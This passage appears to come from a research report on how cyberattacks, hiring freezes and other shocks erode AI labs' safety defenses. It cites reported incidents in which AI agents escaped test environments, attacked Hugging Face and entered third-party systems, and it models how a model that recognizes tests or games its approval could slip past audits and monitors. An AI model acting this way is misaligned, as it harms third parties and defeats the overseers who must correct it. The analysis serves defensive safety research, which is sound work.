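News of the merger came out on July 10, one day before the break-in at Hugging Face began. By then OpenAI had already missed the warnings of May and June and resumed the evaluations, so the merger probably doesn't explain either, although preparations for it may have distracted people earlier. The merger could help later safety work, because safety staff who work closely with researchers may hear about strange behavior sooner, or it could hurt that work, because their manager also has research goals to meet.

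The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied this: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, such as biological risks and hacking (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI says they all report to Jain, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

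Constantin argues that no single team now has the whole picture, which would be a worrying change after an incident in which different groups held different pieces of information. But the preparedness team existed in May, June and early July, and still no one put the warnings together. Having someone who receives all the reports and has the authority to act on them matters more than the team's name. By OpenAI's account, that person could be Jain.

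OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, caused a more public dispute in October. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI said it had "parted ways" with them after an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. The researchers believe the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

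According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which he described as part of his job. Balesni was working with other companies on ensuring that AI models can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. OpenAI has not given specifics, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. A company can have good reasons to protect confidential information, especially about hacking.

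The dismissals may affect what other employees report, whatever the reason for them. The researchers warned in their letter that the company's messages about the dismissals had made people less willing to disagree openly. Fear of punishment had a similar effect on some controllers in Zurich. No published figures show whether OpenAI's staff now raise fewer concerns.

### Robinson's case for nuclear-style safety

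David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team until he resigned and explained why in The Atlantic in October 2026. He wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error", a method he thinks no longer works as AI becomes more capable. He thinks his former colleagues are smart and well-meaning but rush from one launch to the next without enough care. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he cited the failure to control models during testing as an example.

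Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants. He calls for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that he also points to aviation. He argues that AI companies don't know how to work this way but people in other industries do.

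Trial and error suits most software because a company can correct a fault after customers find it. It works badly when the first error could be very harmful, or when others bear the harm, as Hugging Face did. The incident also supports his call for redundancy. OpenAI had several safeguards that might have caught the agents but had not applied them to this test. In its technical report, OpenAI now calls for overlapping, independent controls and warns against trusting any single one.

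The comparison has limits. A nuclear plant's design stays much the same for decades, and its operators can learn from a long record of failures. AI labs have published far fewer reports of their failures, and each new model may behave in ways the last one did not. Perrow would add that extra safety devices can backfire. Robinson's call for slower planning is easier to apply to AI labs than the engineering, because it would give staff more time to understand a model before they test it at scale. But managers might resist, partly because a lab that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors.

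OpenAI answered that it is tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It added that it is keeping its models' abilities within the limits of what it can handle safely. OpenAI addressed the safeguards more fully than the pace of work. But Constantin reports that in the week Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI shelved the launch of a version of its new Astra model because it had failed the company's own safety tests.

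### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's response after July 20 went much further than its repair two weeks earlier. The company blocked ExploitGym, shut down the family of research models involved and locked away the copies. It then paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for its latest models intended for release. At the end of August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, at what the company called a significant cost.

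OpenAI also began requiring monitoring of written reasoning in the kind of work it had previously left out. The requirement covers training by reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the incident, can use tools. If a very serious alert comes in, responders should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default after such an alert, whereas on June 27 the evaluation continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The company was still working out which behavior counts as serious, so it is unclear whether the June alert would have qualified. It also plans to specify which teams must respond, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

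Few companies publish such a detailed account of their own failure. OpenAI invited the outside researchers back twice, gave them more complete data and did not pay them, though it let them use its models for free. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) credit the company for this but object that it chose the investigators and decided what they could see. Three people had six days on site to examine more than a thousand long transcripts, and they relied heavily on AI to read them, including GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident.

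OpenAI then searched its records for similar behavior. By late September it had notified dozens of third parties about misaligned activity by its models during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). In some cases agents had bypassed access controls, while in others they had only posted unwanted material on websites. OpenAI considered the attack on Hugging Face the most severe case it had found, but its review was still under way.

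## What do these theories predict for an AI lab or AI regulator after a shock?

These theories predict that a lab would soon return to releasing models at its usual pace, while its defenses would take much longer to recover. A regulator that relied on the lab's reports would be late to notice the weakened defenses. Nobody has tested these predictions on an AI lab. Because Reason's model can fit any accident in hindsight, the predictions are useful only if someone writes them down before the shock, along with the results that would prove them wrong.

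### Six predictions

Rasmussen's account of cost pressure implies that managers will first cut work that nobody misses right away. In a lab, that means drills, tests of the monitors and searches for unreported faults. This prediction has the best support from other industries, since the Texas City refinery cut most of its training staff and kept producing fuel.

These theories predict that temporary exemptions from safeguards will outlast the emergency. Each week without harm makes the missing safeguard look less necessary, a process Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance. Similarly, controllers at Zurich kept taking long night breaks after shifts no longer had enough staff to make the breaks safe.

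Turner's theory suggests that staff will explain away more alarms. After a cyberattack, they can easily attribute anything odd to the repairs under way. They will often be right, so a rise in dismissed alarms is weak evidence that they are missing real problems. A lab can learn more by planting fake alarms among the real ones and counting how many its reviewers catch.

Snook's theory of practical drift implies that nobody will know the state of all the defenses. The security team will know which accounts it has closed and the evaluation team will know which tests it has postponed, but each will plan as if the other's safeguards were working.

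Perrow would expect repairs to cause new faults, because people quickly change many connected parts and cannot foresee how the changes will interact. A lab that makes five times as many changes should have about five times as many faults even if each change is no riskier, so a test of this prediction should compare faults per change before and after the shock.

Finally, output should recover before the safety margin does. This follows from what Woods and Branlat call exhausted capacity. Staff cover for missing colleagues, releases return to schedule, and managers see no reason to fill the empty posts.

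| Prediction | Theory | Sign that would confirm it | Sign that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers cut unseen work first | Rasmussen | Hours spent on drills and tests fall by a larger share than hours spent on products | They fall by the same share or less |
| Exemptions outlive the emergency | Vaughan | Most are still in force after staff and equipment return | Staff close most of them on time |
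| Staff explain away more alarms | Turner | Reviewers miss more planted alarms | They catch as many as before |
| Nobody knows the whole picture | Snook | Managers, asked separately, list different safeguards as switched off | Their lists match one another and the records |
| Repairs cause new faults | Perrow | Faults per change rise | Faults rise only in line with the number of changes |
| Output recovers before the safety margin | Woods and Branlat | Releases are back on schedule while posts are empty and tests overdue | The margin recovers first, or both recover together |

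Labs change quickly even in calm periods, so a fair test would also need to compare affected labs with unaffected ones. One predicted change can also make another harder to measure. If managers cancel the drills that use planted alarms, they lose the evidence about whether reviewers are missing more real alarms.

### The outages of November 2026

One of several technology failures in November 2026 was a clear case of repair work disrupting service. On November 17 an internal network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified messages went down. The NSA called this "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". Organizations were hurrying to install patches after an October alert about serious flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a programming language that runs websites around the world. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the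 outage to this patching and said that some systems had not come back up as expected (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, 2026). The disruption lasted three days (Matishak, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, 2026). The agency had pointed to its "multiple layers of redundancy" and said that its most important capabilities kept working (Toropin and Tucker, *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down*, 2026).

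Microsoft's outage five days earlier was a better example of a latent condition. In July the company had updated the servers that route traffic to its email service, introducing a defect that made tasks inside a server wait for one another. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft missed the defect because it had focused its load tests on weaker machines.

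Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that exposed the defect on November 12. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the chat program Teams had moved to the email servers, and North American use was at its peak. All three were within normal limits. A preliminary report had put the lost capacity at nearly 14% and attributed it instead to an unrelated problem the day before. At that level, each remaining server would carry about 16% more traffic (1 / 0.86), even before any arrived from Teams. When a server froze, its traffic moved to the next one and froze that too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

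Recovery was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers as soon as they restarted. Engineers also could not fix the problem by undoing the latest change, because the defect was months old. The fault interrupted both ordinary work and Microsoft Defender, a security product. *Microsoft 365 Outage Cause* (Ticong, 2026) describes concern about whether customers could receive critical security alerts.

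In the same week, a network malfunction at the FAA stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase, and Apple blamed an internal update for its own outages. Officials and the companies found no link between the failures and no sign of a cyberattack, so this was not a known common-cause failure. Only the NSA case clearly involved urgent repairs, because Microsoft has not said what its July update was meant to fix.

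The outages also cannot show that hurried repairs fail more often than careful ones, because organizations patched many systems that autumn and nobody reports the ones that restarted normally. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, blames how company boards think about return on investment. That would fit the prediction that managers cut unseen work first, but testing this would require comparing the companies' maintenance budgets before and after.

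### A cyberattack and a hiring freeze

At a hypothetical lab, automated monitors send 100 alerts a week to eight reviewers. Each reviewer can check 15 a week, so the team has some spare time.

In month 1, attackers steal staff passwords and enter the internal network. The security team disconnects part of it, replaces every password and borrows three of the reviewers. Ordinary programs that still use the old passwords set off alarms. Managers grant 12 exemptions, each with a sensible justification, to keep a training run going. One of them allows an evaluation to run without the monitor that reads the model's reasoning.

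Two large customers leave in month 2, and the lab freezes hiring. Two of the borrowed reviewers return to a pile of unread alerts. Their manager cancels the quarterly drill with planted alarms so they can catch up, and nobody outside the team notices.

In month 3 a reviewer resigns, and the freeze rules out a replacement. The backlog now exceeds four weeks of work. The product teams have lost few people and release a new model on schedule.

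The manager then tells the reviewers to close any alert that looks like a side effect of the new passwords without reading it. This is the right decision for nearly all of these alerts. It removes half the backlog at once and about 40 alerts a week after that. Also in month 4, an engineer installing an urgent patch accidentally switches off logging on one group of computers. Those computers stop producing alerts, which looks like another improvement.

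The head of safety leaves in month 5, and three managers divide up the job. Each of them learns about some of the exemptions. By month 6 the backlog is gone and the chief executive declares the recovery complete, but seven of the 12 exemptions are still in force and the logging is still off.

| Month | Reviewers | Alerts to check per week | Weekly capacity | Backlog at month's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
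| Before | 8 | 100 | 120 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 140 | 75 | 260 |
| 2 | 7 | 120 | 105 | 320 |
| 3 | 6 | 110 | 90 | 400 |
| 4 | 6 | 70 | 90 | 120 |
| 5 | 6 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| 6 | 6 | 70 | 90 | 0 |

The invented lab shows how all the figures a board usually sees could recover while reviewers check fewer alerts than before the attack, though an invented case cannot confirm a prediction. To notice this decline, the board would have to ask how many alerts staff closed without reading and which computers had stopped sending alerts.

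### What the regulator sees

Suppose a regulator requires this lab to report every three months the number of incidents in which a model took access it did not need. The reported number is the number of real incidents multiplied by the share the lab detects. Before the attack there were 20 incidents a quarter and the lab detected 80% of them, so it reported 16. In months 4 to 6 there are 30 incidents and the lab detects half, so it reports 15, and the regulator sees a slight improvement.

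The report also arrives late. At the end of month 3 the lab asks for six more weeks, and the regulator agrees because the lab's staff are overloaded. At the end of month 6 the lab asks for another six. The regulator's newest figures are then from month 3, before the rule about unread alerts, the faulty patch and the departure of the head of safety. If the six-week delay becomes normal, the regulator, like the lab, will have kept an emergency exemption after the emergency ended.

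The attack also strains the regulator, which reassigns evaluators to investigate the break-in and postpones its review of a lab that had suffered no shock. A market crash would strain the regulator more, because several labs might ask for extensions at once and even the EU AI Office has only about one evaluator per company.

Outside evaluators already depend on what a lab lets them publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and state where it had relied on redacted material, but a regulator with only the public version would have to trust METR's judgment. After a shock, a lab that fears falling behind competitors would have more reason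 to redact.

Two plans could shorten the delay. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would regularly publish reports on unexpected model behavior, though these would cover only what OpenAI detects. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Evaluators inside the invented lab could have seen the exemptions in month 1, but this would help the regulator only if the evaluators could report to it without waiting for the lab's approval.

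### Replacing lost staff with AI models

A refinery that loses an operator needs months to train a replacement, but an AI lab can start more copies of its own model the same day. Older industries had nothing comparable, so their record may be a poor guide to how long a lab would stay short of staff.

Anthropic reported that its model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024 (金融界, *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写*, 2026). Claude also works on model evaluations and safety audits.

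Research is less automated. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from general instructions while people supervise. Claude did no part of the measured work entirely on its own. Anthropic based the figure on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, but Claude investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated Claude's share. If Claude misjudges its own work, the figure may be wrong in the same way.

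These figures support the hope that AI labor could restore lost capacity. Claude's judgment has also improved. Anthropic found that Claude's choice of the next research step matched a human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). Tokenfeed reports that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the problems that human code reviewers missed. If human reviewers miss 10% of problems, adding the Claude reviewer would cut that to about 6.7%.

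However, that result concerns a model working alongside people. The lab in the example would be short of reviewers, so it would be tempted to replace them with the model. The result does not show how many of the problems people catch would then get past the model.

Replacing staff in several layers with one model can also make the layers fail together. Suppose each of three layers misses a fraction m of hazards and a fraction β of those misses is common to all three, as in the beta-factor model. The chance that a hazard gets past all of them is about

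βm + [(1 − β)m]³

The table applies this to invented figures in which the model is twice as good a checker as a human team.

| Who runs the three layers | Misses per layer | Shared part of the misses | Hazards that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three teams | 10% | None | 1 in 1,000 |
| Three teams | 10% | 10% | 1 in 93 |
| Copies of one model | 5% | 10% | 1 in 196 |
| Copies of one model | 5% | 50% | 1 in 40 |

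The copies do worse than three fully independent teams if they share more than about 2% of their misses. But human teams in one company also share blind spots. If those teams share 10% of their misses, the copies do worse only if they share more than about 21% of theirs. The dispute is therefore largely about how often copies of a model overlook the same thing. A high rate seems likely because they all had the same training, though different instructions and information might lower it. None of Anthropic's three measurements covers this overlap.

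Humans already check only a small share of the work AI does. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that an automated system screened every action before they took it. The system blocked about one decision in 47,000. Each week, other monitors flag around 100,000 transcripts after the agents have acted, and a person sees about 50 of them. This may be a good use of scarce human attention, but nearly all of the review depends on automated systems ranking the transcripts correctly.

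AI labor may also be unavailable when a lab needs it most. If a cyberattack forces the lab to disconnect the computers that run its models, it loses its substitute AI reviewers. After a financial shock, managers could cut AI reviewers faster and less visibly than human ones, because they can move computing power from safety work to paying customers without laying anyone off. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. The company calls this figure conservative because it counted work that served both safety and capabilities as capability research.

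If a lab replaces staff with AI systems, the replacements may themselves be a hazard because their goals could conflict with safety, which was not a concern with replacement operators at a refinery. The Decoder reports Anthropic's warning that as AI systems build their successors, occasional misalignment could become more common and harder to understand, until people can no longer control it.

### Why a shock might make a lab safer

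The pessimistic predictions assume that the amount of dangerous work stays roughly the same while the capacity to check it falls. A shock might instead slow development more than it weakens the defenses. If the invented lab had halved its experiments after losing a quarter of its reviewers, each remaining reviewer would have had fewer alerts to check than before the attack. The FAA made a similar cut in 1981, when it reduced flights after the air traffic controllers' strike.

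Labs can also stop faster than most dangerous plants. The MIC in Bhopal's tanks needed cooling whether or not the plant was producing, and planes in the air have to land. A lab can pause a training run, save the model and resume months later. OpenAI paused part of its training after the Hugging Face incident, which was expensive, but the pause itself created no danger. Labs don't have this advantage with a model that customers depend on, and no one can recall a copy that attackers have stolen.

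Stopping quickly also requires somebody to decide quickly. In July, OpenAI's responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after an alert. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, or about 1.3 million an hour. At that rate, agents would make more than 7 million decisions in five and a half hours.

A shock can also bring more scrutiny. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the Hugging Face incident in an essay calling for slower AI progress. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary, adds that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. But that incident drew attention to safety because it was a safety failure, and a market crash would more likely lead investors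 to ask about costs.

Finally, a lab might have money to spare, or might move researchers from delayed products to safety work. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in the autumn of 2026. It had also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, about six times as much. Its cash could carry it through a short shock without cuts to safety, but in a long one it would be under pressure to keep its computers earning money to meet those commitments. Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

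When the danger rises therefore depends on the type of shock. An attack that shuts down a lab's computers stops experiments as well as monitoring, so the danger may not rise until managers restart the work. A hiring freeze leaves the computers running with fewer people watching them. In the invented lab, the riskier period probably began when managers granted exemptions to keep the training run going, since they could have left it paused until the reviewers came back.

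## How could a misaligned model pass undetected through weakened defenses?

A misaligned model could pass undetected through a lab's defenses if each layer missed it for a different reason, or if a shared weakness made all of them miss it. Strain makes the separate misses more common and can also create a shared weakness, for example when a lab short of reviewers hands several checks to copies of one model.

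Suppose the invented lab is training a new model during the six months after its cyberattack. The model has learned to get its work approved rather than to do it well. On most tasks the two aims produce the same result, so nobody has noticed.

### A hazard that reacts to testing

Unlike the MIC at Bhopal, which reacted with water in the same way whether or not anyone was reading the gauge, a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Frontier models are increasingly able to do this, according to *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s summary of its May 2026 report.

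In Reason's Swiss cheese model, the holes open, close and move, but the hazard has no influence on where they are. Layers with separate staff and budgets should therefore rarely miss the same thing. But if a misaligned AI model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, that behavior is itself a coupling factor, and an audit, a pre-release test and an outside evaluation may all miss the misalignment because of it, however independent the people who run them.

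A misaligned model could pass undetected without planning to deceive anyone. It may have learned to behave one way on short, tidy tasks that resemble tests and another way on long, messy ones. Similarly, a bus whose brakes fade only under a full load would pass every inspection if the mechanics always tested it empty.

A faulty AI system can also look fully available, which Shelby (2026) calls silent degradation in *The AI Resilience Gap*. For example, a bank's lending model may become less accurate when the bank takes on a new kind of customer. It still scores every application on time, so outage alarms don't go off. An AI monitor used as a layer of defense could fail the same way, missing twice as many problems as before while still delivering a verdict on every transcript.

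### Checks inside the lab

Staff first check the training itself, looking for tasks that reward the wrong behavior and monitoring what the model does as it learns. At the invented lab, they might notice that some tasks give full marks for work that only looks finished.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, explains which problems such checks can find. A task that directly rewards cheating leaves signs in the training data. There may be no signs if the model picked up a bad habit earlier, from the text it first learned from, or if many examples look harmless individually but together teach the wrong lesson. Anthropic reviewed its training tasks and fixed many faults before training began, but it missed some and had not measured how effective the review was.

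This layer needs time before the training run starts and engineers who understand the tasks. A lab under strain would be tempted to shorten the review, because expensive computers may stand idle until it is over.

In an alignment audit, people search a trained model's behavior and internal computations for hidden aims. *AuditBench* (2026) compares audit tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors that researchers planted. A tool's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Tools that helped auditors with the easier models often made their results worse on the harder ones. Success on models with planted behaviors is therefore weak evidence that an audit would find a fault nobody planted.

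Auditors need access to the model's internals, enough time, and independence from the team that trained it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a new 24-hour alignment review before using it widely inside the company. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that the most concerning behavior emerged only afterward. A day is too short to observe how a model behaves on tasks that last several days. Strain would reduce the auditors' time, and also their independence if managers lent them to the training team.

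Tests before release put the model through a large number of set tasks. They are good at finding frequent misbehavior and poor at finding rare misbehavior. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of tasks, the chance that n tests reveal it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks, the chance of catching it is about 10% with 1,000 tests, 63% with 10,000, and 95% with 30,000. These tests require computing power and people to design realistic tasks and read the results. A lab that ran 10,000 tests instead of 30,000 to save money could still report that it found no misbehavior. These probabilities assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. If it recognizes every test and behaves well, running more tests of the same kind does not help.

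Labs also use new models for their own work, and monitoring them on these real tasks reveals behavior that is too rare for tests to catch or that appears only in long projects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring caught the model working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. In each case the model was trying to finish a user's task, and the monitoring found no long-term deception. But in separate tests, Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had examined at completing hidden side tasks undetected, which the company treats as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from AISI, found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

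Monitoring needs coverage of every place where the model works, reviewers with time to follow up alerts, and some check that does not rely on the same model. The invented lab lost coverage and reviewers, and staff closed many alerts unread. If the new model did something odd to get its work approved, the resulting alert could easily have been one of those closed unread.

### Outside evaluation, release and incident response

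Outside evaluators can catch mistakes that everyone inside a lab shares. Anthropic (2025) published its pilot report on sabotage risk with reviews by an internal stress-testing team and by METR. The internal team is independent of the report's writers but depends on the same budget, so a financial shock could weaken both. But outsiders do not replace the lab's own work. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1, although an outside partner saw the model read files beyond its test environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

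Evaluators need access, time, their own specialists and secure computers. An incident can also disrupt their work. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people, and it paused its highest-risk tests of this kind. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that most evaluations could resume, after staff tightened internet access and added live monitoring. The pause was sensible load shedding, but while it lasted, no lab could get those tests from AISI, and a lab in a hurry might have released a model without them.

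The decision to release a model publicly is a layer of defense only if someone can still refuse. That person needs accurate reports from the teams responsible for all the earlier layers, and must not depend on the launch for a bonus or a promotion. Strain threatens both conditions, because overloaded teams report late and a lab that has lost customers is under pressure to release a product it can sell.

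After release, millions of users may also notice problems that a few hundred testers missed. Anthropic argues that if one of its earlier models had consistently pursued a bad aim, the company would have seen warning signs by now. It concedes that a model could in principle do nothing noticeable for months after release.

The reports behind such decisions can be unintentionally incomplete. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes missing bioweapon filters on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. The gap was still open when Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, and the report did not consider those platforms. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but it has changed its risk rating for February from very low to low and now considers it more likely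 that there are similar gaps it doesn't know about. These filters protect against dangerous requests from people, not against misaligned models, but the case shows that a risk rating can be wrong because its writers left out part of the system.

Incident response, the last layer, can find what the others missed, limit the harm and correct the cause. It needs complete records, investigators with no other urgent work, and someone with the authority to stop a model.

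In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company wanted to disclose them quickly and relied on an AI agent for the search, but the agent overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff found that set in August while collecting material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those, and no further case of similar severity turned up.

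The fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and an outside review helped bring it to light before the reviewers had read anything. All four incidents stemmed from a configuration error that connected tests built by one partner company to the internet, although the instructions told the model that it had no access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security and also to the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Correcting the configuration would have fixed only the security problem.

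### Weaknesses that the layers share

If layers share a weakness, adding more of them helps little. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared weaknesses in seven techniques that researchers use or propose for giving AI models the right aims. They judged each technique against seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which it has a real chance of failing:

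- Safety costs more money or performance than developers will accept.
- AI abilities advance extremely far or in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to feign good behavior.
- Several AI systems collude.
- Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, leads to bad behavior in general.
- Judging a piece of work is about as hard as producing it.
- Good behavior in training does not carry over safely to new situations.

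| Technique | How it works | Failure modes that apply | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favors the ones they prefer | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | Another model does the rating, following written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A less capable supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
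| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker models, and a stronger model learns from the result | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but is not supposed to pursue goals | 1 | 2 |

Of the 49 combinations of technique and failure mode, 27 are weaknesses. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the cheapest to add to current methods, but they share five of the seven failure modes, so a lab that used all three would have less protection than the number of techniques suggests. The last failure mode affects every technique except Scientist AI. It is the only one that debate and representation engineering share, so those two complement each other well. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses,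 but both are so costly that Dung and Mai doubt private labs will adopt them.

These results are judgments from theory and published research, not measurements, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. A mark in their table does not show how likely a failure is. The table counts two failures for iterated amplification, but their text adds two more, feigned good behavior and collusion. Most importantly, they left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which they consider promising because they work differently. The comparison therefore suggests how a misaligned model could emerge from training that used several techniques, but does not show that it would get past the later layers.

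Strain that weakens every layer of defense at once can greatly raise the chance that a misaligned model passes undetected. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model faces four independent layers, each with a 10% chance of missing it. It passes all four with probability 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If strain raises each miss rate to 30%, the probability becomes 0.3⁴, or about 1 in 123, which is 81 times as high.

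Now add a probability s that the model has some property, such as the ability to recognize tests, that defeats all four layers at once. If each layer otherwise misses the model with probability m, the chance of undetected passage is

s + (1 − s)m⁴

| Chance of a shared weakness (s) | Undetected passage, normal (m = 10%) | Undetected passage, strained (m = 30%) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.81% | 81 times |
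| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.91% | 8.3 times |
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.8 times |
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 1.15 times |

With a 5% chance of a shared weakness, the same strain raises the danger only from 5.0% to 5.8%. Strain adds about 0.8 percentage points in every row. The proportional increase is largest, a factor of 81, where the layers are independent, because the danger there was tiny to begin with.

The table holds s constant, but strain can raise it. If the lab replaced its auditors, testers and monitors with copies of one model, s might rise from 5% to 15%. The chance of a misaligned model passing undetected would then reach 15.7%, and nearly all of the increase would come from the new shared weakness. The most damaging decisions after a shock may therefore be those that make several layers depend on the same thing, even if each layer still performs well when tested separately.

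### Is misalignment rare or obvious?

All of this assumes that a misaligned model exists. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its most capable models have a severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behavior in general. Its earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed no sign of one. When its researchers deliberately trained misaligned models, the bad behavior was usually easy to see.

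*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong forum post analyzing the report, points out that much of this argument depends on one claim, that current models are not good at hiding what they do. If that claim is wrong, several of the reasons for confidence fail together, as layers of defense with a shared weakness would. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations, and adds that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. After the hacking incidents, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from very low to low.

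A clean record is still evidence, but its value depends on the layers that produced it. Let p be the chance that a model is misaligned before anyone checks it, and m the chance that a misaligned model gets through all the checks. If an aligned model always gets through, the chance that a model with a clean record is misaligned is

pm / (pm + 1 − p)

Suppose we initially put the chance that a model is misaligned at 2%. If checks would miss a misaligned model 10% of the time, a clean record lowers that chance to 0.2%. If strain raises the miss rate to 30%, the same record lowers the chance only to 0.6%, and if the miss rate is 90%, only to 1.8%. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence that the model is aligned when checks are under strain, even though the record looks the same.

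Obvious misbehavior can also continue for a long time. OpenAI's agents often wrote openly about cheating, and staff had seen warning signs weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The objection is a good reason to think a well-hidden misaligned model is unlikely today, but it is less reassuring about a lab whose staff have stopped reading alerts.

### Would one strong layer be enough?

The forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) argues that a lab with limited money might do better to build one excellent defense than several mediocre ones when the adversary is intelligent. Unlike a flood, a capable attacker can look for the weak point in each barrier, and may get through many weak layers with little more effort than one. More layers also make a system harder to understand as a whole, which was Perrow's complaint about safety devices.

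The shared-weakness calculation partly supports this. With s at 5%, adding a fifth layer that has the same weakness as the others leaves the danger at 5.0%, even if that layer otherwise misses only 10% of misaligned models. Adding one that misses half of them but does not share the weakness cuts the danger to 2.5%. The benefit of a new layer therefore depends more on how it differs from the existing ones than on how good it is by itself.

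This does not justify relying on a single layer. OscarD would prefer a simple and very strong argument that an advanced AI is safe, but grants that such arguments are hard to find and may have unforeseen flaws. The evidence for any layer that labs have now is much weaker than such an argument. Audit tools fail on some kinds of trained model, and Anthropic's review of training tasks missed some faults.

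### From undetected to catastrophic

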